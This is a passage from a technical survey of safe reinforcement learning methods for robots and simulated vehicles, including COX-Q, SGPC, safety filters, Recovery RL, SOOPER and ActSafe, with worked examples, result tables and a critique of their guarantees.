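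For example, let the limit d be 1 and the predicted cost 0.9, so r is 0.1. If both variances are 0.04, g* is (1, 0) and the cost gradient is (0.6, −0.8), then s is 0.024. With η = 10, the full step would change the first action component by 0.4 and raise the predicted cost to 1.14. The rule reduces the step size to 0.1/0.024, or about 4.2, so the component changes by about 0.17 and the predicted cost is exactly 1.

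If the predicted cost is already above the limit, COX-Q takes the full exploration step when the direction is expected to lower cost, and no step otherwise. A tiny change in the estimates can therefore switch exploration on or off. Li and colleagues note that near the best policy, this switching only adds random noise to the actions.

COX-Q therefore adjusts the size of the trust region according to recent costs. The region should shrink when recent costs are above the limit and grow when they are below it. The published formula has the opposite sign, so anyone reimplementing COX-Q should follow the description instead.

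This adjustment also helps with a weakness of the step-length rule. The critic estimates cost as if the robot returns to its ordinary policy after one exploratory action, but COX-Q can alter every action in an episode. If each change adds 0.1 to expected cost and γ is 0.975, the total discounted increase could reach 0.1/0.025 = 4, even though each step is within the budget by itself.

Li and colleagues prove that their formulas give the best direction and step length under these rules, but they do not prove a limit on violations during training. They acknowledge that COX-Q cannot control the cost of collecting data when the cost critics are inaccurate, especially early in training.

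### Truncated quantile critics

COX-Q's critics predict a distribution of future rewards and costs instead of a single average. Each critic represents this distribution with 25 or 32 values, called quantiles. To form a training target, the algorithm pools and sorts the quantiles from all the critics, and can then drop the highest rewards and the lowest costs. For example, if ten pooled cost values are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, dropping the two zeros raises their average from 2 to 2.5, which counteracts underestimation of the cost.

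Li and colleagues dropped low cost values only in the speed-limited tasks. In navigation, where hazards are rare, dropping these values slowed learning, so they kept all the quantiles and updated the policy with a cautious estimate based on the upper half of the cost distribution. COX-Q explores using optimistic cost estimates but updates its policy using cautious ones.

Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026) argue in *COP-Q* that treating uncertainty about reward and cost separately can make the estimates too conservative and so reduce sample efficiency.

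### Results on speed and navigation tasks

An on-policy method has the same cost in training and testing. COX-Q adds exploration only during training, so its training and test costs can differ.

The experiments compared COX-Q with four on-policy methods and four off-policy ones, including CAL and ORAC, over ten runs per task. In four speed-limited walking tasks, COX-Q learned faster than the on-policy methods and earned high rewards. Its test cost soon fell almost to zero, while its training cost levelled off near the limit. The robot therefore used most of its cost budget for exploration. Other methods exceeded the limit during training on at least one task. The paper gives the limit as 5 in the main text but 25 in the appendix.

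CAL probably learned more slowly here than in its original tests. Li and colleagues gave it one update per step instead of 20, because reusing data heavily made it too cautious when each step's cost was either 0 or 1. The original speed tasks used the robot's speed as the cost, which gives the critic more information. The comparison therefore does not show whether COX-Q needs less data than CAL in the setting that suited CAL best.

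On five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, COX-Q's reward was similar to or higher than that of the other off-policy methods. The advantage was clearest in CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1. Its training and test costs exceeded the limit early on, when the critics underestimated cost, but both later settled below it. The on-policy methods stayed within the limit but earned much less reward.

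The researchers also tested the same critics without optimistic exploration and with ORAC's exploration. All versions earned more reward than the baseline methods on the four tasks tested, so the critics seem to explain most of the improvement. In the speed tasks, ORAC's and COX-Q's exploration both raised training cost, but COX-Q kept it within the limit.

In navigation, the three versions performed similarly. Reward and cost directions conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, so COX-Q's projection rarely mattered. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimated costs are the main obstacle in these tasks. They suggest replaying the most informative records more often to train the cost critic.

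### Results in simulated driving

The driving tests had three scenarios: overtaking on a highway, crossing an intersection and turning at a T-junction. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side had a cost of 10 and ended the episode. Each algorithm trained for 512,000 steps and then drove 2,000 test episodes. The version of ORAC tested here used the same type of critics as COX-Q, so the two differed mainly in their exploration rule.

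Each cell below gives the number of test collisions, the number of test episodes that timed out, and the number of collisions and road departures during training after the first 5,120 steps.

| Algorithm | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a PID Lagrangian penalty | 331 / 0 / 3,697 | 183 / 0 / 4,969 | 195 / 0 / 5,513 |
| SAC with a Lagrangian penalty | 194 / 2 / 1,570 | 33 / 0 / 1,755 | 55 / 0 / 1,965 |
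| CAL | 186 / 1 / 1,544 | 23 / 1 / 739 | 36 / 17 / 1,675 |
| ORAC | 97 / 887 / 3,215 | 18 / 12 / 3,589 | 28 / 86 / 3,837 |
| COX-Q | 99 / 0 / 1,665 | 12 / 0 / 1,123 | 21 / 5 / 1,794 |

COX-Q had 48% to 69% fewer unsafe events during training than ORAC. It also avoided ORAC's tendency to wait until time ran out, most noticeably when overtaking. CAL had fewer unsafe events during training than COX-Q in all three scenarios, but COX-Q had a lower collision rate in testing.

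These results come from one training run per algorithm and scenario, so the difference between 12 and 18 collisions at the intersection could easily be due to chance. The difference in training events between COX-Q and ORAC is much larger.

None of the methods came close to meeting the cost limit of 0.01, which allows roughly one unsafe event per 1,000 episodes. When overtaking, COX-Q had 103 collisions and road departures in 2,000 episodes, about fifty times as many as allowed. The limit is hard to meet partly because other cars in the simulator change lanes instantly and without signalling.

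Li and colleagues set the cost limit near zero so that the car's cost would stay above it, which let them test how COX-Q handles conflicts between reward and cost. They also turned off the trust-region adjustment, which would otherwise have stopped exploration, so the driving experiments test only part of the algorithm.

### Reducing oscillation with SGPC

Even with accurate cost estimates, the Lagrangian method would oscillate around the limit. Safety-Guiding Policy Constraint (*SGPC*; Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) adds a second penalty that does not weaken when the policy becomes safe. The method works during policy updates, on states from the replay buffer, and does not change the robot's actions while it collects data.

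If the current policy's action looks unsafe, SGPC tries small random changes to it and picks the candidate with the lowest sum of predicted excess cost and 0.1 times the size of the change. Suppose the original action's predicted cost exceeds the limit by 0.3, and a change of size 0.2 reduces the excess to 0.1. The new action scores 0.12 and the original 0.3, so SGPC pulls the policy towards the new action. The weight of this pull grows whenever SGPC finds a safer action and otherwise stays the same, so if the policy becomes unsafe again, the correction starts at its previous strength.

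Liu and colleagues tested SGPC on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per task. In Walker2d, adding it to SAC with a Lagrangian penalty reduced the average test cost from 27.1 to 1.5 and raised reward from 921 to 2,831. In CarGoal, it reduced the cost from 25.9 to 13.0 but also lowered reward from 34.8 to 31.8. These costs come from test episodes, so they do not measure violations during data collection.

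SGPC was much more sample-efficient than on-policy methods. After 3 million steps in PointGoal, SAC with SGPC had a reward of 25.6 and a cost of 12.6, while CPO had a reward of 7.1 and a cost of 19.4. CPO may have needed more training, since on-policy methods were still improving on several tasks. But in Milosevic and colleagues' tests, CPO's reward was only 20.4 after 10 million steps, which is less than SAC with SGPC earned in 3 million, although the set-ups may differ.

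## How filters, recovery policies and SOOPER hand over to a safe controller

CPO, CRPO and COX-Q make a policy safer by updating it, so an unsafe policy keeps acting until an update corrects it. A second controller can intervene earlier, during the episode. When the robot drives towards a hazard, the second controller turns it away, and the episode continues without a violation. The learner then needs fewer updates to undo unsafe changes. However, the second controller must work before training starts, and building it requires additional knowledge or data.

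### Correcting one action or taking control

A safety filter checks every action the policy proposes. If the action is unsafe, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe one; otherwise, the robot carries it out unchanged. In both cases, the policy proposes again at the next step.

One common type, the model predictive safety filter, plans ahead using a model of the robot's motion and a bound on the model's error. At each step it searches for a sequence of, say, twenty actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. For every error the bound allows, the sequence must keep the robot within its limits and end in a region where a simple, known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The robot carries out the first action, and the filter plans again. If the error bound holds and a safe plan exists at one step, another will exist at the next.

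A recovery policy takes over completely when danger is likely, often for several steps. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a task policy on reward alone and a separate recovery policy to avoid danger. A safety critic estimates the discounted probability that an action will lead to a violation, defined here as entering an unsafe state. If the estimate for the task policy's proposed action is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

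Recovery RL needs examples of danger, but not a model of the robot's motion in advance. The researchers collected these examples deliberately, for instance by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot arm lifts one block without toppling the others, they recorded 20,000 steps before training. In later tests, 1,000 steps were enough, but performance was much worse with none. The method therefore replaces some uncontrolled violations during training with supervised ones beforehand.

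### Training a drone behind a filter

In most early uses, the filter was added only after training, so the policy had never experienced its corrections. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested PPO with the filter in place during training. The main task was to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone, along a figure-eight path in five seconds. The drone earned up to 1 point for each of 250 steps. The path extended slightly beyond the position limits, so perfect tracking was unsafe. Each step outside the limits on position, speed, tilt or rotation counted as a violation.

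They made three changes to training. The filter corrected unsafe actions, the reward included a penalty for each correction, and episodes began only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan. The penalty was

α × ‖proposed action − executed action‖²,

where α sets its weight. For comparison, they trained PPO without a filter, either with no penalty or with a fixed penalty β for each violation. They trained every version five times and tested it from 100 safe starting states. CPO did not converge on these tasks, probably because the drone has many state variables and is hard to keep safe.

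| Training method | Training steps in violation | Final reward with filter | Final reward without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 82.8% | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 67.0% | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 0.23% | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 0.22% | 202 | 202 |

The filter almost eliminated violations during training. The remaining 0.22% occurred because the researchers let the filter exceed the limits slightly, at a penalty, when it could not find a plan that met them. In the final tests with the filter, no policy violated the limits.

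Filtered training was also more sample-efficient. To pass a reward of 200, PPO with no penalty needed 2.5 times as many steps, and the fastest version trained without a filter needed 1.8 times as many. Some of this gain came from the safe starting states, which significantly improved learning. The gain in final reward was smaller, about 7% over PPO with no penalty and 2% over the best fixed penalty. Results varied by about 14 points across training runs and starting states, so the 2% gain is well within the variation.

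Planning at every step raised the computing time for training from 2.3 to 11.6 milliseconds per step. In a fast simulator, the filtered version would therefore need about twice as much computing time to reach a reward of 200, even with 2.5 times fewer steps. On a physical drone that acts 50 times a second, each step takes 20 milliseconds with or without the filter, so fewer steps would mean less flying time.

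The researchers also trained policies in a more realistic simulation and then flew them on a physical Crazyflie. The best filtered policy earned 316 of a possible 375 points, compared with 264 for PPO with no penalty and 312 for PPO with β = 1. The filter was less reliable in this simulation, with violations in 2.7% to 11.9% of training steps, depending on α. The simulation randomly varied the drone's physics, and the filter's error bound excluded the largest errors the researchers had measured. The filter also depended on data from unprotected flights, which the researchers used to build its motion model.

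### Why an agent can come to depend on its filter

The policy trained with α = 1 earned the most reward with the filter but only 31 points without it. It depends on the filter because of how the learner records corrected actions.

Suppose the robot among hazards proposes driving straight into one. The filter makes it turn left instead, and the robot earns a reward of 1. The learner can record this reward for either the proposed action (driving straight) or the executed action (turning left).

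On-policy methods need to record the proposed action, because their gradient formula assumes that the policy chose the recorded action. Learning then works as if the filter were part of the environment. Because the filter prevents harm when the policy proposes driving at a hazard, training doesn't discourage that proposal, and the policy fails when the filter is removed.

The correction penalty lowers the policy's reward when the filter changes its proposed action. If the proposed and executed actions differ by 0.5, a penalty weight of 1 lowers the reward from 1 to 0.75, while a weight of 0.1 lowers it only to 0.975. In the drone experiment, a weight of α = 10 was enough to preserve the average reward without the filter, although results varied widely between tests. Every policy still violated the limits when it flew without the filter, so a high reward did not mean the policy was safe.

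Off-policy methods can record either the proposed action or the executed one. The executed action can serve as an expert's example, but a learner that records only that action learns nothing about the one it proposed. In the block-lifting task, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that a task policy trained on executed actions rarely succeeded, because it could keep proposing the same unsafe actions. Recovery RL therefore trains the task policy on the proposed action and the safety critic on the executed one, since the critic has to learn which movements are dangerous.

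*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) found that training with a safeguard benefits on-policy methods more than off-policy ones, but that the agent always risks becoming dependent on the safeguard. Adding the filter only after training avoids this risk, but the policy never adapts to the filter. In *FAITH* (2026), which learns the filter from data, reward fell for this reason when PPO did not train through the filter.

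A filter can also prevent premature convergence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, 2023) describes a robot that looks for treasure near a volcanic crater. The short route takes four moves and passes the crater, while a detour takes eight. After a few falls, the robot may settle on the detour and stop collecting data about the short route. A filter that blocks only the fatal moves lets the robot learn the short route, but the robot may still fall in if the filter is removed.

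One solution is to store the blocked actions with a penalty and use them to train a second policy. The main policy then copies the second policy's behaviour in the states where actions were blocked. This way, the learner trains on the blocked actions without the robot carrying them out.

### When learned safeguards react too late

A filter with an accurate model can rule out violations, but a learned safety critic can only estimate the risk. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar et al., 2020) trains a critic to overestimate the chance of failure. If an action looks too risky, the policy proposes another, up to 100 times. If none is acceptable, the robot takes the least risky one. This method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Some failures occurred even when the permitted chance of failure was zero, because the critic was inaccurate early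 in training. Lowering the permitted chance of failure also slowed learning.

Training the safeguard beforehand avoids some of these early failures. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first trained a safety policy in simulation, then used it to protect a second policy that learned to reach different positions. They tested this on a cart balancing a pole and on a simulated drone. Any move outside the permitted range counted as a mistake and ended the episode.

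The safety policy's critics predicted how many steps the policy would need to return the system to a stable state. To be cautious, the estimate averaged the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. In the cart task, the safety policy took over when this estimate exceeded 70 steps and handed back control when it fell below 30.

The number of mistakes depended strongly on the safety policy. The researchers trained four safety policies for the cart and used each in three training runs. One policy allowed no mistakes in any of its runs, while another allowed more than 25. All the mistakes occurred after the safety policy had taken over, so the system had detected the danger but switched too late. In one typical case, the critics' estimates diverged sharply just before the failure, which suggests that the safety policy's training had included few similar situations. Similarly, Thananjeyan and colleagues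 found that in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred.

Switching earlier makes the cart safer but restricts what it can learn. When the safety policy took over at 30 steps instead of 70, no run had a mistake, but the cart reached far fewer of its target positions. Even with the later switch, it reached about 70% of them, compared with 98% for a learner without the safety policy. The safety policy kept the cart away from the ends of the track, and some targets were close to them.

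Preparing the safety policy also took more data than the protected learning that followed. The cart needed 2 million simulated steps for the safety policy and 500,000 for the second policy, while the drone needed 2.5 million and 1 million. Researchers can reuse a safety policy for new targets, which spreads its training steps over several tasks. But for a single task, counting only the steps after the safety policy is ready makes the method look more sample-efficient than it is.

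### What a violation costs on a physical robot

A simulator can start a new episode instantly, but a physical robot may need a person's help. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over a carton of milk while taking it from a fridge. Someone has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton, and the robot collects no data in the meantime.

Suppose an episode lasts 20 seconds, one episode in ten ends in a violation, and each violation stops the robot for two minutes. Ten episodes then take 200 seconds of running and 120 seconds of waiting, so the robot is idle for more than a third of the time. Environment step counts don't include this delay. On a physical robot, a method that uses slightly more steps but causes fewer violations can therefore finish sooner.

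Ending an episode early also limits what the robot can learn from it. If a robot keeps crashing in the first corridor of a maze, it collects no data about the second. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that PPO failed to converge without filtered actions if every violation ended the episode. Their unfiltered drones were in violation for most training steps, so most episodes would have ended almost immediately. By contrast, Li and colleagues' simulated car learned faster when leaving the road ended the episode. Whether early termination helps therefore depends on how much the robot needs the data from the rest of the episode.

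A recovery policy can avoid both the delay and the lost data by returning the robot to a nearby safe state. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested this approach, Recovery RL, on a surgical robot arm that used only camera images to reach a target without touching obstacles. It achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method, and two to twenty times as many in simulation. Most of the competing methods used the same pretrained critic, so much of the improvement probably came from handing over control instead of only penalising risk. The number of successes per violation does not show how many steps each method needed to reach a given level of skill.

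### How SOOPER decides when to switch

Recovery RL uses a fixed risk threshold for each action. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proposes SOOPER, which instead checks whether the robot could still complete the episode within its cost limit if a safe fallback policy took over. The fallback policy can come from a simulator or from recorded data. It may perform the task poorly, but it must be safe from the start.

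SOOPER learns a model of the environment from all the steps collected so far. The model consists of several neural networks, and the spread between their predictions, σ, measures uncertainty. For a proposed action a in state s, the pessimistic cost estimate is

Q_c(s, a) = E[ Σ_k γ^k (c_k + κ σ_k) ],

where the robot takes action a first and then follows the fallback policy. The sum runs over all future steps, c_k is the predicted cost k steps ahead, and κ sets how much uncertainty adds to the estimate. The policy keeps control at step t if

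C_t + γ^t Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d,

where C_t is the discounted cost already incurred in the episode and d is the cost limit. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

For example, let d be 10 and γ be 0.99. After 50 steps, the robot has a discounted cost of 4 and proposes continuing along a familiar route. The model predicts a further cost of 6, and uncertainty adds 2, so Q_c is 8. Since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605, the total is

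4 + 0.605 × 8 = 8.84,

and the policy keeps control. If the robot instead proposes a shortcut through an unfamiliar area, the predicted cost might again be 6, but uncertainty might add 5. The total would then be

4 + 0.605 × 11 = 10.66,

so the fallback policy would take over.

The shortcut may be safe. If more data reduced the uncertainty term from 5 to 2, the same action would pass. It would also pass with the original uncertainty if the robot had incurred no cost earlier in the episode, because the total would fall to 6.66. A robot that has used little of its budget can therefore enter areas that the fallback policy would avoid.

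Switching is safe because the previous action passed the same test, which included the expected cost of using the fallback policy afterwards. The robot therefore always has enough budget left for the fallback policy to complete the episode. The proof assumes that the fallback policy keeps control once it takes over, but the published pseudocode repeats the test at every step. Anyone reimplementing SOOPER should add a rule that keeps the fallback policy in control after the switch.

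Data collected after a switch still improve the model, but they are probably less informative because the robot is following a policy it already knows. If the fallback policy takes over at step 300 of a 1,000-step episode, the robot learns little about better ways to do the task from the remaining 700 steps.

### Simulated episodes that end at the switch

SOOPER trains its policy in the learned model, where unsafe behaviour does no harm. Each simulated episode ends where the fallback policy would take over on the real robot. The policy being trained then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback policy would collect from there.

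Suppose the fallback policy would collect a reward of 12 over the rest of the episode, while another route that passes the safety test would collect 20. The learning policy receives 12 if it triggers the switch to the fallback, so it learns to take the other route. If no route that passes the test gave more than 12, switching would be the right choice. The policy can learn this with ordinary reinforcement learning, without a Lagrangian penalty. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, which helps it gather the data needed for new routes to pass the test.

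Wendl and colleagues tested a version of SOOPER in two tasks where simulated episodes did not end at the switch to the fallback policy. Its costs stayed high because it received no signal that its actions would trigger the fallback policy. When simulated episodes did end at the switch, the real robot used the fallback policy less as training progressed.

### Results in simulation and on a race car

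The main comparison covered five simulated tasks, including walking, navigating among hazards and driving a race car. The researchers trained each fallback policy in a simulator whose physics differed from the final task, as would happen with a real robot. They compared SOOPER with CRPO, a Lagrangian method and SAILR, an earlier method that also switches to a fallback policy. Each method started from the same initial policy and had five training runs. Each estimate of reward and cost used 128 episodes.

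SOOPER was the only method whose average cost stayed within the limit throughout training in all five tasks. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that met the limit. CRPO and the Lagrangian method are not designed to be safe during training, so SAILR is the more relevant comparison.

In a separate test of how much the initial policy contributes to learning speed, the researchers halved the radius of the goal in a navigation task, which made it harder to find. SOOPER and SAILR both started from a policy trained on the larger goal. SOOPER also used that policy as its fallback, while SAILR used a simple braking rule. SAILR stayed safe but learned more slowly. Two versions that learned the task from scratch did not converge within 200 episodes. A useful initial policy therefore saved a lot of data, in addition to any benefit from the switching rule.

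CRPO combined with SOOPER's switching rule was safe, but it consistently learned more slowly and earned less reward than SOOPER. The switching rule can therefore protect other learning algorithms, but SOOPER's faster learning also depends on how it trains in the model.

In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres while choosing an action 60 times a second. Its fallback policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback policy's reward, and average cost stayed within the limit throughout. In a second test, the fallback policy came from 25,000 recorded steps, or about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it safely.

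This is stronger evidence than simulation alone, because the car learned while driving and had to cope with real delays. The car may still have touched tyres, since collisions counted against the budget according to the car's kinetic energy, and slow contact used up less of it than a crash. The results also leave out the data needed to produce the fallback policy, which was 2 million recorded steps in one navigation test.

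### What SOOPER's guarantee requires

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER's expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. Because the limit applies to average cost, a single episode can still exceed it. A second theorem bounds the total reward lost during training compared with the best safe policy. If the environment is regular enough, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. For small problems, other researchers have proved results about how often a learner has to use its fallback policy.

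The most important assumption is that the fallback policy is safe from the start, under every version of the environment that fits the initial knowledge. If the limit is 10 and the fallback policy has an expected cost of 12, an accurate test will hand over control to an unsafe policy at the first step. The proof also assumes that, from any state, the fallback policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. This is a strong requirement because the learner may reach states the fallback policy never encountered in training. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' cart failed when its safety policy took over in such situations. SOOPER can detect this weakness because it predicts the fallback policy's cost from the current state, but only if the model's predictions and uncertainty estimates are accurate there.

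The other assumptions concern the model. The true behaviour of the environment must always lie within the model's stated uncertainty, its random disturbances must follow a normal distribution, and the learner must know in advance how sharply the dynamics, rewards and costs can change. The experiments used neural networks, which do not guarantee that these assumptions hold. One experiment tested a different kind of disturbance, adding random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. SOOPER still met the cost limit, so the assumption about disturbances may matter less in practice than a sufficiently cautious fallback policy.

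The theorem also requires a very large weight on uncertainty. Take γ = 0.99, a state with four variables, costs of at most 1 per step, disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a value of 1 for the remaining constants. The required κ is then

(0.99/0.01) × (1 + √4) × 1/0.1 = 2,970.

An uncertainty of 0.001 would add about 3 to the estimated cost of every step, three times the largest possible real cost. With a limit of 10, the fallback policy would take over almost immediately, and the robot would learn very little. In a test on the cart and pole, larger weights made safety more reliable but lowered the reward. Users therefore have to choose the weight by experiment, and the theorem may not apply to the value they choose.

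SOOPER also needs training to be divided into episodes. Once the fallback policy takes over, the learner regains control only when a new episode begins, so a robot that runs continuously could remain under the fallback policy indefinitely. Wendl and colleagues call learning without resets an open problem.

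## How ActSafe and SBSRL avoid settling too early

A pessimistic safety test, like the one SOOPER uses to decide when to switch, rejects behaviour that might be dangerous, including some that is safe but unfamiliar. If the robot never collects data about this unfamiliar behaviour, the test keeps rejecting it, and learning can stop at a poor policy, which is a form of premature convergence. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) propose algorithms, ActSafe and SBSRL, that deliberately collect the missing data while staying within the cost limit. Both learn a model of the environment and estimate where its predictions are unreliable.

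### A safe route that looks dangerous

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a long route or a short one, and the cost limit is 10 per episode. The long route earns a reward of 12, and the robot has used it often enough that its model's upper bound on the cost is 3. The short route would earn 20 and has a true cost of 6, but it crosses a slippery floor where the robot has never driven. The model correctly predicts a cost of 6 for the short route, but given its uncertainty, that estimate could be too low by up to 8. The worst-case cost is 14, which is above the limit, so the robot takes the long route.

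Every further episode on the long route adds data only about that route, so the uncertainty about the short route stays at 8 and the robot keeps earning 12. Optimism about reward doesn't help, because the safety test would reject the short route even if the robot expected a reward of 100 from it. In McCarthy and colleagues' maze, ORAC escaped a similar trap by assuming the lowest plausible costs while exploring, but that can lead to safety violations during training.

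The data that would help may lie somewhere less rewarding. Suppose a side passage off the long route has the same slippery floor. It earns 11 and has a worst-case cost of 9, so the robot is allowed to use it, but a robot that only maximises reward never will. If ten episodes in the passage reduced the uncertainty about the short route from 8 to 3, the short route's worst-case cost would fall to 9 and the robot could take it. Those ten episodes would give up 10 units of reward in total, which the short route would make up within two episodes.

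When the limit is on average cost, another way to avoid settling too early is to choose between the two routes at random. A robot that tossed a coin would have a worst-case average cost of 8.5, which is within the limit, and it would soon learn that the short route is safe. But if the short route's worst case were 1,000 instead of 14, the robot could take it in fewer than 1% of episodes, and a limit on every episode would forbid it completely. The proofs for ActSafe and SBSRL also cover only policies that choose one fixed action in each situation, so they don't apply to a robot that chooses by coin toss.

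### Other reasons for settling early

Even when no safety test forbids the short route, a robot can settle early because its policy has become too predictable. Suppose a few bad early attempts have reduced the probability of turning onto that route to 0.001. With twenty episodes per batch, the robot tries the turn about once in fifty batches, or once in a million steps.

Many learning algorithms counter this by rewarding entropy, a measure of how random the policy's actions are. Random actions don't guarantee variety, though, since a robot that twitches left and right may never leave its starting point. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, instead maximise the entropy of the states and actions that the agent visits, subject to a limit on cost. Their method minimises

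−entropy + β · max(0, excess cost)²,

where β sets the weight of the penalty. They prove that the final policy comes close to the most varied behaviour that the limit allows. The proof does not keep earlier policies safe, and the objective contains no task reward, so the method is a way to gather varied data before learning a task.

Near the cost limit, updates can also become too small to make progress, either because a barrier like C-TRPO's shortens them or because CPO's line search rejects every candidate. The robot may already have data that point to a better policy but be unable to reach it in such small steps. Hysteresis reduces this problem. Milosevic and colleagues' tests of C3PO offer only weak evidence that small updates cause the robot to settle too early.

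Each cause needs a different remedy. More randomness helps a robot that has stopped trying the turn, but not one whose safety test forbids the turn. If a policy is stuck at the limit, larger batches and a wider margin help, but they add no information about a route the robot never takes.

### How ActSafe expands the safe set

ActSafe's model predicts the next state from the current state and action. In the theoretical version, the model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near past data and large elsewhere. Let μ_n be the prediction and σ_n the standard deviation after n episodes. A candidate f for the true dynamics is plausible if, for every state variable, it satisfies

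|f(s, a) − μ_n(s, a)| ≤ β_n σ_n(s, a) for all s and a.

The factor β_n is large enough that the true dynamics are plausible with probability at least 1 − δ. The pessimistic cost of a policy, P_n(π), is its highest expected cost under any plausible dynamics f.

Learning starts with a set of policies known to be safe. After each episode, ActSafe adds every policy π for which the set already contains a policy π′ with

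P_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ b.

D is an upper bound on the difference between the two policies' costs, based on how differently they act. As the model improves, P_n(π′) falls, which allows a larger D, so the set grows.

In its first phase, ActSafe ignores reward and picks the safe policy with the highest total uncertainty along its path, Σ_t ‖σ(s_t, a_t)‖. In the example, it might choose the side passage, because the model's predictions about the slippery floor are uncertain. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising reward within the safe set.

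The theoretical set grows extremely slowly. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, the maximum cost is 1 per step, random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the next state and the cost each change by at most 1 per unit of change in the action. If two policies' actions differ by 0.001 at every step, D is about 100, which is the highest possible cost of an episode. With a margin of 5, ActSafe could add only policies whose actions differ by less than 0.00005 from those of a policy already in the set.

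The practical version therefore drops D and accepts any policy whose worst-case cost under the plausible models is at most b. As and colleagues call this set more conservative, but it can include policies far from every earlier safe one. These policies are still safe if the true dynamics are among the plausible models, because the worst-case cost is then at least the true cost.

### What ActSafe guarantees

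As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is at most b in every episode. They also prove that exploration eventually finds a good policy. Let R_H be the set of policies that ActSafe could reach in H expansions if it knew every cost to within ε. After n* episodes of exploration, it can choose a policy π̃ that satisfies

max over π in R_H of V_r(π) − V_r(π̃) ≤ ε,

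where n* is the smallest n for which

n / (γ_n β_n⁴) ≥ K (H + 1) T⁶ / ε².

T is the number of steps in an episode, and γ_n, the information gain, measures how much the collected data could reduce the model's uncertainty. K depends on the number of state variables, the noise, and the largest possible costs and rewards.

Halving ε multiplies the required number of episodes by at least four, and doubling the episode length T multiplies it by at least 64. For T = 100, T⁶ is a trillion. The theorem proves that a finite amount of exploration is enough, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how much.

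Like SOOPER's proof, this one needs a safe policy at the start, normally distributed noise, and costs and dynamics that change at bounded rates. It also assumes that policies are continuous and that the dynamics have bounded complexity and belong to a class of smooth functions that matches the Gaussian process. It assumes the reward and cost functions are known, so the robot would know where the hazards are and be unsure only of how its actions move it.

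### ActSafe's experiments

As and colleagues first tested the Gaussian process version of ActSafe on a pendulum and on a pole attached to a cart. Each algorithm explored for ten episodes and then used its model to swing the pendulum or pole upright. ActSafe incurred no safety cost while exploring. A version that relied on the model's average prediction was unsafe, as was OPAX, an earlier method that explores without a safety limit. But ActSafe ended with less reward than either.

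For tasks with camera images, ActSafe used several neural networks instead of the Gaussian process, much as SOOPER does. The robot had a budget of 5 million steps and a cost limit of 25. The first 200,000 steps were a warm-up in which violations carried no penalty. After that, ActSafe violated the limit much less in Safety Gym than two other model-based methods and CPO. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, one of the model-based methods.

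Three harder tasks lacked the reward that normally guides the robot towards its target. In one, the robot earned a reward only when it was almost touching a button. ActSafe earned much more than a greedy version that collected data only by pursuing reward. ActSafe exceeded the limit once, in the goal-reaching task. On a cart-and-pole task with similarly rare rewards, the greedy version and one that acted at random both failed to find a useful policy. A version with a bonus for uncertainty found one, but ActSafe did better.

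These are the clearest results in favour of directed exploration, but they don't prove that the safety limit caused the greedy version to fail. When rewards are rare, a greedy learner can fail even without a limit, because it gets too little feedback to guide it. Running the greedy version with and without the limit would separate the two explanations. In the ordinary Safety Gym tasks, where rewards guide the robot, LAMBDA, which doesn't explore to expand a safe set, earned slightly more reward than ActSafe.

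On the cart-and-pole task, the limit even seems to have reduced the data needed. ActSafe learned the task after 1 million steps of exploration, while OPAX, which had no limit, failed after 1 million and succeeded after 1.25 million. As and colleagues suggest that the cart reached the rewarding states sooner because the limit kept it in a smaller area.

### What happens when expansion stops early

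*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) compares two rules for when to stop expanding. In its tasks, an agent moves over a grid and knows where each move leads, but not the safety or reward of each cell. It must stay in cells whose safety value is above a threshold, and it assumes that this value changes by at most L per unit of distance. With L = 0.08, if a cell's safety value is at least 0.2 above the threshold, the agent can conclude that all cells within 2.5 units are safe. The agent must also be able to reach a new cell and return safely.

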